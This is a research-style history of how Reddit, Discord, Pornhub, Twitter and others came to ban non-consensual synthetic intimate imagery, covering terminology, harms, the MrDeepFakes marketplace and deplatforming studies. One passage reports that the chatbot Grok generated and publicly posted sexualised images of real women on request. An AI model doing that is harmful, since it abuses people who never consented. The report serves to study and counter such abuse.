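# How Platforms and Communities Came to Ban Synthetic Intimate Imagery, 2017 to 2026

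## What synthetic intimate imagery is and who can restrict it

Synthetic intimate imagery is nude or sexual imagery of an identifiable person, made or altered with software. This report covers imagery of people who did not consent to it. The software need not be AI. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) includes pictures made with an ordinary photo editor as well as those made with the newest image models. AI's main effect has been to reduce the skill and time needed to make such imagery.

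The modern history starts in late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos that put the faces of famous women on the bodies of pornographic performers. Over the following years, Reddit, the chat service Discord, the video site Pornhub, the livestreaming site Twitch and the code host GitHub wrote rules against such imagery or the tools that make it. Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share AI models, did the same later. These platforms moved at different speeds, and some went much further than others.

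The username became the general word "deepfake", which means realistic synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened, such as a politician giving a fake speech. Sexual deepfakes dominated early on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2019 study that classed 96% of deepfake videos as pornographic. Researchers have no agreed name for sexual deepfakes. NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) usually includes real photographs as well, while AIG-NCII, SNCEI and NSII all mean roughly the synthetic kind. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) notes that the choice of term varies by research field.

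### The trouble with "pornography"

Newspapers and much of the public say "deepfake pornography", a term many victims and researchers would rather avoid. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that activists object mainly because the word "falsely implies consent and legitimacy". People first raised this objection before AI, against "revenge porn", the popular name for sharing someone's real intimate pictures. Love Is Respect's *Words Matter with Technology-facilitated Abuse* records that some victims feel "porn" trivialises or misdescribes their images. The 19th (2024), a US news site, also reported the view from child protection that the label affects how police, juries and doctors see these crimes.

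Some people defend the word "pornography" when the images show adults. A speaker in a video from Global Child Exploitation Policy grants that it correctly conveys that someone has turned a person into sexual entertainment, and that the public understands it faster than the alternatives. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) avoids it as a general term but uses it when reporting survey questions and findings, so as not to confuse readers. Many specialists now prefer the umbrella term "image-based sexual abuse", which covers both real and synthetic images. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, or CCRI, credits that term to the legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley. The objectors to "pornography" have the better case on accuracy, since the lack of consent is the central issue, but many of the rules use the older word, including Reddit's 2018 ban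 on "involuntary pornography".

### Harms and targets

Most of the evidence on harm covers real and synthetic images together. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries. Among those who had experienced any such abuse, 61.4% named at least one harm, most often to their mental health, and women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report mental health harm. Ding and colleagues describe a wider effect, in which women retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. In counts of what people make and request, the large majority of subjects are women. Women were the subjects of 96% of the 2,083 models of real people that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, sorted by apparent gender. They were also the subjects of 289 of the 321 deepfake requests on Civitai in *A Marketplace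 for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), though most of those requests were not openly sexual. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, found that women made up 80.9% of the people whom users of the chatbot Grok had sexualised. But in the survey by Umbach and colleagues, more men than women (9.4% against 6.6%) said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or sexual. These figures are not directly comparable, because public sites are full of celebrities, whom a population survey will hardly ever reach, and a survey can only record images that the respondent knows about. The survey question also covered any alteration, however crude. Women are plainly the main targets of the public trade, but it would be wrong to conclude that men are rarely victims.

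### Three technical stages

The first stage was face-swapping, in which software learns a person's face from existing pictures and fits it over the face of a performer in a real sexual video. According to Ding and colleagues, early programs required considerable technical skill and gave uneven results, so beginners needed someone to teach them, which is one reason forums mattered so much.

Nudify tools take a photo of a clothed person and generate a naked body to match. DeepNude, an app from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its training pictures were all of women. Its successors grew into a business that the news site Indicator estimated at more than $36 million. Because these tools can work from a yearbook or social media photo, they also made more people likely targets. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*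 (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) observes that fabricated images increasingly depict private individuals, often from the maker's own school or workplace.

The third stage uses general image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions. Developers train most of them by adding noise to images and teaching the model to reverse the process. An image model that others build on is called a base model, and the two most important in this history are Stable Diffusion, from 2022, and Flux, from August 2024. A base model can draw people in general. To make a likeness model, which draws one particular person, someone trains the base model further on pictures of her, usually through a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces.

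That step changed what there was to ban, from a single face-swapped video that a site can delete to a likeness model that can produce any number of new pictures. Nothing in the model file has to be sexual, because the same model that makes a portrait may also make a nude. A host that judges uploads by their sample images can therefore find nothing wrong.

The stages overlap. People still use face-swapping, and today's nudify tools may well run on general image models, though Ding and colleagues note that the operators don't disclose which models they use. Some chatbots, including Grok, can now alter a photo on request without an adapter.

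### Closed services and open-weight models

The developer of a closed service keeps the model on computers it controls, and users send requests and get pictures back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces, so anyone can download them and run or modify the model on their own computer. Some services fall in between, letting customers do some further training without giving them the weights, but the distinction that matters here is whether people can download them.

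*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of this to a copy that somebody has downloaded. The paper is about the most advanced general AI systems, but the list applies equally to image generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes release as irreversible because a determined user will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere, even if a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face deletes its own. Deleting that copy does stop many casual users.

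Open release is useful because it allows private use, independent testing and cheap adaptation for people whom the big companies ignore. Most of those people do not want to make nude images of real people. The safety of a closed service depends on its operator. Grok is a closed service, and Fontana and colleagues found that about 3% of its public image-making conversations on the social network X in February and March 2026 produced sexualised images of real people. The operator of a closed service can fix such a problem, but it may choose not to.

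### Who can intervene

Many parties besides the developer have some power over the imagery. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to group the technologies involved into eleven categories in five roles. Each category has an operator who could help restrict the imagery.

| Role | Category | What it contributes | What its operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | Pictures from which a model learns | Remove sexual and non-consensual images |
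| Creation | Generative AI models | The ability to make the image | Build in safeguards; withhold the weights |
| Creation | Generative AI interfaces | A website, app or chat window | Refuse requests; close accounts |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | An audience | Delete posts; ban users |
| Discovery | Deepfake creation communities | Advice and shared files | Close the group |
| Discovery | Search engines | Links to tools and images | Demote or drop the links |
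| Discovery | Advertisement platforms | Customers for nudify tools | Reject the adverts |
| Discovery | App stores | Downloads of nudify apps | Remove the apps |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms | Storage for code, models and datasets | Delete files; ban uploaders |
| Infrastructure | Critical service providers | Hosting, domain names, logins | End the service |
| Payment | Payment processors | Revenue | Drop the seller |

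Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a woman he used to work with. He finds a nudify tool through an advert on a social network, though he could as easily have found one through a search engine or an app store. The tool's website is an interface to a model, which the site's owners may have taken from a developer platform. The dataset used to train the model may include intimate pictures of women who never agreed to their use. One company hosts the website and another handles the login. He uploads a photo from her social media page and pays by card. Other users in a chat group advise him on how to get a more convincing result. Then he posts the picture where her colleagues will see it.

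Most of the eleven categories have now played a part, and the others easily could have, but the woman probably learns of the picture only once it has an audience. Notice and takedown, which requires a service to remove material after a valid report, can help her only at that point, when other people may already have saved the picture. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove material after such a report. Several companies earlier in the chain could have acted sooner, and some of them serve a large part of the market. In an Indicator audit of 85 nudify sites, which Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62, and Google's login worked on 53. Much less is known about what happens to the rest of the chain when one of these companies pulls out, which Ding and colleagues list as a question for future research.

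The companies that can stop the man depend on the technical route he takes. If he knows how to use open-weight models, he can download a base model and a likeness model and make the picture on his own computer, without a nudify site or the advert, login and card payment that go with it. The base model's developer and the site hosting the files can stop him only before he downloads them.

At the other extreme, Elon Musk's companies ran Grok's model, its interface and the channel that distributed its images, so they could have intervened at any of the three. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: getting a tool, getting a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere public. On X, a user could do all of this by replying to a woman's photo with a request, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

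### Rule, enforcement, acceptance and volume

People who say a platform "banned deepfakes" may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement over whether bans work comes from confusing them.

A written rule is the text of a law or a site's terms, and it is the easiest to document. Enforcement is what anyone does when somebody breaks the rule, and it can fall far short of what is written. In a 2024 audit of X that Fontana and colleagues cite, reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images taken down quickly.

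Acceptance is what a community's members regard as normal. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 Reddit submissions from the second half of 2025, and found that many members knew about the regulations and were unconcerned. Among the wider public, by contrast, the typical respondent in each of the ten countries that Umbach and colleagues surveyed strongly disagreed that people "shouldn't get upset" over a fake sexual video of themselves. Even so, 1.8% of respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share one.

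Most readers want to know how much imagery people make or share, but this is the hardest thing to measure. Nobody can count pictures that never leave a private computer, so researchers count forum posts, uploaded models or downloads. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 15 million downloads of likeness models on Civitai, but each download could have led to thousands of images or none.

Events in the spring of 2025 show how one of the four can change without the others. On April 28 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and within a week MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for this material, announced that it was closing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other sites over the following months. Activity around synthetic imagery on those sites stayed at or above the level they estimated it would have reached without either event, and they saw no evidence that the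 sites were taking anything down. The Act did not require platforms to remove imagery until May 2026, so a new rule was coming but had not yet affected enforcement on those three sites or the volume of imagery.

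## November 2017 to February 2018: Reddit's face-swap forum and the first bans

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which users start and volunteers moderate, under rules the company sets for the whole site. Long before the first AI face-swaps, members of the subreddit r/CelebFakes were making fake nudes by hand in a photo editor, pasting celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Members of r/YouTubeFakes did the same to well-known YouTubers. Reddit left both forums open even after March 2015, when it banned nude images posted without the subject's permission.

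The user called "deepfakes" first posted his videos to r/CelebFakes, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). The videos soon had their own forum, r/deepfakes. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University and an unsigned chronology from Journalism Design both date the forum to November 2, 2017, but Vice reports that fans set it up some weeks later.

### From a few thousand visitors to 90,000 subscribers

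The story reached a wider public on December 11, when Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (2017). The article opened with a video that put the face of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*, on a performer's body. The man who made the video told Motherboard he was just a programmer working from home. The Daily Dot found the story particularly shocking because he was not an expert in machine learning.

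Copying him took some technical skill until January 8, 2018, when another Reddit user released FakeApp, a desktop program that ran the face-swapping software for people who could not set it up themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer could now make a face-swap video, though processing one brief clip took eight to twelve hours, according to Dazed's *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting*. Cole later recalled in Vice that more outlets took up the story as the videos became easier to make.

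Most of r/deepfakes' subscribers joined after FakeApp's release. The Week's *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit*, which appeared after that release, reported more than 15,000 subscribers, and Dazed was still using that number at the end of January. On February 7 Vice reported that the forum was approaching 90,000, and the BBC's final count was 91,000. Even if Dazed's number was some days old, the forum grew about sixfold in roughly two weeks. Cole's first article had not drawn that many people. News of the first bans probably brought in some of the new subscribers, because those stories also told readers where the videos were.

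Subscribing to a forum takes one click, so the 90,000 subscribers were mostly an audience. In January, Journalism Design counted a little over 2,500 subscribers to the separate subreddit for discussing FakeApp. That number is at best a rough guide to how many people were trying to make the videos.

The moderators of r/deepfakes prohibited using the faces of children and of people who were not celebrities, but they let members use famous women's faces without consent. Some posts were harmless, such as clips that put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he had never appeared in, and one member told critics that the community's work was "not with malicious intent". But the moderators controlled only their own forum. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reported that people were already making face-swap porn of classmates and former partners, and FakeApp worked as well on their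 faces as on a film star's.

### Twelve days of bans

Discord acted first, closing a chat group called "deepfakes" on Friday, January 26, after the news site Business Insider had contacted the company, the security firm Sophos reported in *Deepfakes AI celebrity porn channel shut down by Discord*. About 150 people had been logged in earlier that day. Members could use the group to discuss the technology and share videos for training the software. Discord treated the fakes as revenge porn, which its policy already banned. It said that such material called for "an instant shut down" of the group and a permanent ban for its users.

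Gfycat, a host for short looping clips where many members of r/deepfakes stored their videos, followed on January 31. It had no explicit rule against revenge porn or fakes, but its terms banned anything "otherwise objectionable", and the company decided that this covered the clips. Users at first suspected copyright complaints, until one pointed out that the missing clips included failed swaps that didn't resemble anyone. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that most clips more than a day old had disappeared while new ones kept appearing, and that some of the harmless Cage videos seemed to be missing too. The vague clause let Gfycat act without writing a new rule, but it gave users little idea of what the company would delete next.

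On Tuesday, February 6, Pornhub told Motherboard that deepfakes were non-consensual content, which its terms already prohibited. Removal depended on other people finding the videos. Pornhub said it removed such content once it became aware of it, and its vice-president, Corey Price, told the news site Mashable that staff were taking down deepfakes as users flagged them.

Twitter announced its ban at almost the same time. Its rule covered intimate pictures "produced or distributed" without the subject's consent, and the word "produced" meant the rule could apply to fakes without being reworded. Sophos' *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* quotes Twitter as saying it would suspend the original poster of such material and any account dedicated to posting it. A later version of Twitter's *Non-consensual nudity policy* keeps both grounds for suspension and makes the suspension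 immediate and permanent.

On February 7, The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018) still described Reddit as one of the largest sites without a ban. At around 1 p.m. Eastern time that day, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, and an administrator announced new wording for the site's rules. Reddit also closed r/CelebFakes and r/YouTubeFakes. Journalism Design lists four more closures, including r/facesets, which users had opened eight days earlier to share collections of face pictures for the software.

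Reddit banned the imagery and r/facesets, which supplied raw material for it, but left open r/FakeApp, where people discussed the program, and two forums for face-swaps without nudity. Vice noted that the methods and programs were still easy to find and that members were already regrouping elsewhere, including on new Discord channels less than two weeks after Discord's ban.

### What Reddit changed in its rule

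Reddit was the only one of the five companies to rewrite a rule in response to the deepfakes. Gizmodo had quoted the old wording a week earlier, and Sophos quoted the new wording.

| | Before February 7, 2018 | From February 7, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | "posting" | "dissemination" |
| Lack of permission | "taken or posted without their permission" | "apparently created or posted without their permission" |
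| Fakes | Not mentioned | "including depictions that have been faked" |
| Place in the policy | Part of one rule that also covered sexual content involving minors | A separate rule |

The old wording suited stolen photographs but fitted face-swaps badly, because nobody had taken a nude picture of the woman whose face appeared, and the naked body belonged to a performer who had presumably agreed to be filmed. Gizmodo said that deepfakes probably broke the rule anyway, but conceded that the borrowed body complicated matters. Replacing "taken" with "created" solved this problem, and the phrase about faked depictions made it clear that the rule covered face-swaps. The word "apparently" also meant that Reddit could act without proving the absence of consent.

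In practice, Reddit's ban on fakes was new, although Sophos described the change as a clarification of an existing ban. That is a fair reading of the text, but Reddit left r/CelebFakes open for almost three years under the 2015 rule, which suggests that the company didn't believe the rule covered fakes.

According to The Week's *Deepfakes*, Reddit told users that it would rely on "first-party reports" for enforcement, meaning reports from the person in the picture, and would take context into account. Only she knows for certain whether she agreed, but, as is usual with notice and takedown, she has to learn of the picture before she can report it. Closing a forum devoted to fakes avoids this problem, which is a reason to think that the closures on February 7 mattered more than the procedure for single posts.

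### The argument that the files were elsewhere

Some members of r/deepfakes had expected Reddit to leave them alone because they uploaded their videos to Gfycat and other hosts and posted only links on Reddit. They saw Reddit as a place to talk and thought anyone who objected to a video should complain to the company that stored it.

The argument has some merit, since Reddit could not delete a file held by another company, and Gfycat broke many of the forum's links without Reddit's help. But members also used the forum to work out how to get around Gfycat's purge. They warned one another off the site, urged people to re-upload their clips elsewhere and kept a running list of services that deleted deepfakes. While r/deepfakes stayed open, a ban by one host meant little more than extra work for its members. The forum could provide an audience for the videos and advice for beginners without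 storing any of the videos itself.

Reddit's earlier rule also counted against the argument, because the 2015 version covered images "posted or linked to on reddit", according to Sophos' *Reddit bans "Involuntary Porn"* (2015). The wording Gizmodo found in January 2018 mentioned only posting, which gave the members slightly better grounds for their confidence. In February, Reddit chose the word "dissemination", which naturally includes links.

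### Why Reddit acted in February

Reddit said it acted because it wanted to be "a more welcoming environment for all users", but that does not explain why it acted when it did. People have since offered four explanations, some better supported than others.

Many users attributed the ban to press attention. Press attention clearly influenced Discord, which acted on the day a reporter called, and Gfycat's purge came a week after Motherboard's second big article on the subject. Its effect on Reddit is less clear, because r/deepfakes closed eight weeks after Cole's first article named the site in December.

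The bans on other sites fit the date of Reddit's ban better. The Week reported that BBC News had described Reddit as "under growing pressure to act" after other sites had introduced bans, and tolerating material that Pornhub had just rejected must have been uncomfortable. But this sequence may make the other bans look more influential than they were. Within a day of Pornhub's statement, Reddit had split one policy into two, rewritten both and chosen several forums to close, so it had very likely begun the work earlier.

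Fear of the law explains little about the bans, at least where the fakes showed adults. Danielle Citron, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, told Wired that the problem "falls through the cracks", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Reddit bans ‘deepfakes,’ pornography using the faces of celebrities*. She saw First Amendment difficulties because the body in the picture was not the victim's own. Copyright offered a surer route, but Charles Duan of the R Street Institute, a think tank, explained that the solid claim belonged mainly to the maker of the original pornographic video, not to the woman whose face had been added. A copyright notice would also remove only a single clip, not the forum. Reddit knew this from 2014, when users posted stolen nude photographs of celebrities and it refused to remove them without copyright notices, as Plagiarism Today's *Reddit’s Non-Stand Against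 Revenge Porn* recounts.

Fakes with children's faces carried a much more serious legal risk. On the morning of February 7, the moderators of r/deepfakes told members that they would ban such videos without warning and report whoever posted them. That afternoon, Reddit announced a stricter rule on sexual content involving minors. Worry about this material may have contributed to Reddit acting sooner, though the company never said so.

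The argument that Reddit acted on principle rests on what it did before deepfakes were known. In 2015 its head of community wrote for CNN (2015) that Reddit had spent months learning about revenge porn and had decided to take "a public stance" against it. *Hate Pages Banned as Reddit Tightens Rules on Violent Content* (Morris, 2017) reports that in October 2017, about a week before r/deepfakes opened, Reddit announced stricter rules on violent content and quickly banned several hate forums. So the company was already becoming less permissive. However, it had let r/CelebFakes openly violate the same principle for years. Reddit did eventually close r/CelebFakes, even though the press was then writing about AI and hardly anyone was complaining about photo editors.

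The most plausible explanation is that publicity and the example of other companies led Reddit to extend to fakes a principle it had held since 2015. Its earlier commitments help explain why the ban also covered handmade fakes, which Reddit could have ignored if it had only wanted to end the bad headlines.

### How users reacted

Reddit announced the change in a public thread that drew more than 13,000 comments. In *Dealing with deepfakes*, Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli (2021) analysed 582 of them using situational crime prevention. This criminological approach focuses on changing the circumstances of an offence, for instance by making it harder to commit or easier to detect, rather than on the offender's character. The researchers adapted its standard list of 25 techniques into a table of measures for online platforms, and read the comments for what users thought Reddit was failing to do.

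Users complained mostly about how Reddit governed the site. They said that enforcement was inconsistent and lacked transparency, that the new rules were sudden and poorly reasoned, and that Reddit waited for trouble before it acted. Some critics wanted more moderation and objected to the company's rigid attachment to free expression even where content was illegal or demeaning. Kikerpill and colleagues concluded that enforcement on Reddit seemed to depend on outside influences, such as media attention or money, rather than on a firm commitment to reducing harm.

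That conclusion fits the order of events, but the comments are weak evidence for it. They show what users believed about Reddit's motives, and users had no special access to the company's deliberations. The study was also qualitative and covered a single announcement, so it cannot show what share of Reddit's users supported the ban.

DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) found mixed opinions on the ban in user comments. One user saw no problem with clearly fake images. Another asked why Reddit would ban fake pornography while allowing videos of people being killed. A third thought attention had obviously prompted the enforcement and was fine with that, but wished Reddit would admit it.

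Other users accepted the ban's aim but doubted that Reddit was serious about it. *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content* (Loveridge, 2018) reported complaints that the change was a public relations move and that the form for reporting violations was several menus deep. Loveridge checked and confirmed the form's location. Users also listed forums that were still open, including one devoted to lurid photographs of underage girls playing sports. These users criticized the ban for doing too little, so a count of comments "for" and "against" it would misclassify their comments.

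A clearly labelled fake still harms the woman in it, because it makes her sexual entertainment for strangers without her consent. The objection that such fakes harm nobody recurs throughout this history, but it treats deception as the only wrong. Reddit's new wording made the woman's permission the test, with no exception for fakes that fool no one.

### The rule after 2018

In January 2020, before that year's US presidential election, Reddit banned impersonation, including maliciously misleading deepfakes, but still allowed satire and parody, according to Sophos' *Reddit bans ‘impersonation,’ but satire and parody are still OK*. The ban covered deceptive fakes, such as a fake speech by a politician, and was separate from Reddit's rule on fake nudes.

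In March 2022 Reddit made it easier to report intimate images posted without consent. It banned 473% more subreddits for such images in 2022 than in 2021, according to MobileSyrup (2023), and account suspensions also rose steeply. Reddit attributed the increase mainly to its updated policies and better detection. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that much of what Reddit removed in 2022 would have stayed up under the older procedure. However, the figures cover real photographs as well as fakes, and they count Reddit's enforcement actions, so they don't show how much of this material was posted.

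New image generators, unlike face-swapping tools, could produce a nude of someone who does not exist. In July 2023 Reddit exempted AI-generated sexual images of fictional people but said that such images break the rule if they show "a real, identifiable person", as Hypertext reported. The exemption is reasonable, since a fictional person has no consent to give. But moderators must still decide whether an unnamed face belongs to a real person, which is easy with a film star and nearly impossible with a stranger's former girlfriend.

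A later version of Reddit's content policy also forbids threatening to post intimate images of someone without their consent, and the ban now covers asking others to make such images. If someone uploads an ordinary photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, Reddit can remove the request and ban the account before anyone answers.

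## 2018 to 2024: The banned community rebuilds on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened on February 15, 2018, eight days after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, and was the community's main home until it shut down in May 2025. In *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*, Patriquin (2025) cites CBC News on the identity of the man who ran the site and reports that it drew more than two billion views over its lifetime.

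Unlike r/deepfakes, MrDeepFakes hosted its members' videos itself, on a video site laid out much like Pornhub. It also had a forum where members asked for technical help, swapped facesets (collections of face pictures for training the software) and requested new videos. A visitor who liked a video could look up its maker, commission another or learn to make one on the same site.

MrDeepFakes was still small when Popova studied it for *Reading out of context*, with about 2,000 videos and a handful of new ones each day. Adverts for other pornographic sites covered most of its costs, and viewers could send video makers bitcoin. Other members of r/deepfakes had moved to Voat, an imitation of Reddit that advertised its tolerance of what Reddit banned. On both sites, Popova found makers labelling their work as fake, with watermarks or with titles that put "Not" before the star's name. Popova concluded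 that they wanted to share the videos among themselves and not with the general public. That may have been true of the makers, but MrDeepFakes was open to anyone, and watermarks didn't prevent outsiders from watching the videos.

### Technical help and requests for pornography

Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, compared r/deepfakes with the MrDeepFakes forum. They took the Reddit posts from an archive that lacked comments from the last few weeks, and manually sorted the threads by topic. For MrDeepFakes, they collected the forum's public text and used its own sections as topics.

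| | r/deepfakes | MrDeepFakes forum |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2017 to February 2018 | February 2018 to August 2021 |
| Threads collected | 1,256 | About 5,200 |
| Technical help | 49.2% of threads | 42% |
| Sharing facesets and other raw material | 3.2% | 20.5% |
| Requests for deepfakes | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Paid requests per month | About 7 | 70 (August 2021) |

Technical help was the largest topic in both places, and some members said they were there for the technology or worked in visual effects. But the site existed to show pornography, so members must have used much of the advice on software and hardware to make it.

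The requests are less ambiguous. Of 742 threads asking for a deepfake, 731 were in the sections for sexual material, which is the basis for the paper's figure of 98.5%. The researchers treat all the requested deepfakes as non-consensual, a safe assumption on a site devoted to celebrities.

Making deepfakes was mostly a hobby on Reddit and became a trade after the ban. The table shows that paid requests rose tenfold, even though the new forum was much quieter overall than r/deepfakes had been at its peak. Raw material also took up a much larger share of the new forum, although r/facesets had probably drawn some of that traffic away from r/deepfakes in its last week.

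### How members justified it, and whom they trusted

Timmerman and colleagues also read 148 threads from the forum's general discussion section and grouped the opinions they found. They offered to pay deepfake creators for interviews, but only one gave an interview.

Some members said outright that sexual deepfakes made without consent were wrong. Others argued that a video is not violence, that new art forms often begin with pornography, or that people had been pasting celebrities' faces onto naked bodies for decades and deepfakes only added movement. Some pointed to demand, and one said he would be "thrilled" if somebody found him attractive enough to deepfake. Of these defenses, only his comes close to addressing consent, but he considers his own rather than the woman's.

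The same members firmly opposed using deepfakes for fraud or deception, partly because they feared it would bring new laws. A few would have accepted limits on the technology to prevent such uses. They also seem to have thought fooling the viewer was worse than using the woman's likeness.

Members expected other platforms to ban them. One praised a Discord group but added "we'll get banned eventually", and another expected the same for a group with no sexual content. Timmerman and colleagues call the closure of r/deepfakes "a cautionary tale" about blanket bans. Reddit removed the technical help along with the pornography, and both returned together on MrDeepFakes, where a beginner who wanted only to learn the skill would also find a market for sexual fakes. The researchers recommend building well-regulated places to learn.

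The warning is reasonable, but the 2018 ban is an imperfect example of what it warns against. Reddit left open r/FakeApp and two forums for face-swaps without nudity. Timmerman and colleagues mention a surviving forum of this kind and say that someone should find out why people preferred MrDeepFakes. Two likely reasons are that the experts were there and that the GitHub pages of popular face-swapping programs sent users to the site for help. The evidence of mistrust also comes entirely from people who were posting on MrDeepFakes, so it would miss anyone content to learn elsewhere.

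### Growth, sellers and prices

By late 2023, MrDeepFakes had grown to 42,986 videos showing about 3,800 named people, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, using public records they collected from the site that October and November without downloading any images or videos. Most of the growth came after 2021, when Google searches for deepfakes were also rising.

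The forum had about 611,000 user profiles, but only 1,880 accounts had uploaded a video, and 657 of them had supplied more than 95% of the collection. Han and colleagues studied the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 95.3% were women, mainly actors and musicians. Just over a third were American and 11% were Korean.

The forum held 830 paid requests and 411 unpaid ones. Among requests that got a reply, the median wait was 16 hours for paid requests and five days for unpaid ones. One seller answered 531 requests. Buyers and sellers mostly negotiated in private, so the prices come from only 58 posts. The average advertised price was $87.50, and the cheapest offer was a one-minute clip for a dollar. The highest figure, $1,500, was a moderator's guess at what a special-effects professional would charge for a scene too complicated for AI.

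Han and colleagues looked for motives in 263 of the paid requests. In nearly a quarter, the buyer linked the request to his sexual pleasure. A few buyers wanted to put a woman in her place, including one who thought a video might "humble her". Another 7% presented their request as a service to the community, because the site lacked videos of a particular star, and some wrote as if they were commissioning art. Han and colleagues consider this last attitude new to research on online abuse. It probably also helped people make the videos with a clear conscience.

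### The rule about celebrities

MrDeepFakes kept r/deepfakes' rule against targeting people who were not celebrities and set minimum follower counts. Targets had to have more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or more than 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch.

The rule treated sexual fakes of private people as wrong, which implied that fakes of famous women were acceptable whether or not the women had consented. Members could follow it and still abuse thousands of women. A second rule forbade showing celebrities "in a negative manner", with rape and humiliation as examples. It similarly implied that putting a woman into pornography without her consent was not negative in itself.

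Like MrDeepFakes, one of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked in 2025 accepts fakes only of adults who meet one of several tests of notoriety. The idea that fame makes a woman available outlasted the forum where it started, and probably reflects what many members believed.

The site enforced its own rules weakly. Of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues checked, 271 (14%) fell far below the follower thresholds, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of those. Two accounts had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of whom were barely known on social media. Some targets may have deleted their accounts because of the videos, which would make 14% too high. But the researchers checked only the most frequent targets, and private people are more likely to appear only once or twice, so the real share was probably higher.

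Moderators intervened selectively in the request threads. One buyer asked for a deepfake of a girl he liked, and another asked for one of his own partner. Moderators let both requests stand, verified sellers replied, and the second buyer later posted a glowing review. But when someone asked for a deepfake of himself and offered to prove his consent, a moderator warned him that some makers would want to verify his identity and that the video might leak.

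The rule may have held some members back. Most of the people checked met its thresholds, and a moderator said that staff screened uploads for private targets, though the 488 "verified" makers were exempt. But makers also had a technical reason to choose celebrities. A convincing face-swap needed thousands of pictures of the target's face from many angles, and only famous people had that much footage available. Newer tools that can work from a single photo have weakened that constraint, which leaves private women with little protection beyond a rule that moderators rarely enforced.

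### Other communities that lost their platform

Deplatforming is when a company removes a community, user or site from a service it depends on. Researchers have mostly studied it in political and hate groups, with fairly encouraging results for the platform that does the banning. *You can't stay here*, by Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, examined Reddit's 2015 closure of two hate forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. According to Ahmed's summary in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), many members left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. However, *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) followed about 70,000 users of three banned forums and found that those who joined the replacement sites while staying on Reddit became more hostile on Reddit as well.

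Members of banned communities go to different places. Ahmed counted 180 interactions in Voat's counterpart to r/fatpeoplehate in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after, but found no pattern common to every forum he examined. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, report that loosely organised groups scattered across Voat's general forums, while groups with a shared ideology gathered in forums of their own. The deepfake community shared a project rather than an ideology, which seems to have had a similar effect.

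*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examined the most similar kind of move, in which two forums left Reddit for their own websites, as r/deepfakes did. The forums were r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women and society for their lack of a partner. The researchers fitted one trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, then measured the jump between the two. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for the Trump forum and 73% for the incel forum, and newcomers also became rarer.

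The users who remained posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, but the ban had not made them more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the sites and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active on Reddit and posted less after moving. The busiest quarter cut back the most, though people selected when they were busiest would tend to post less later anyway. Hostility towards the group's enemies rose among the Trump supporters and did not change significantly among the incels.

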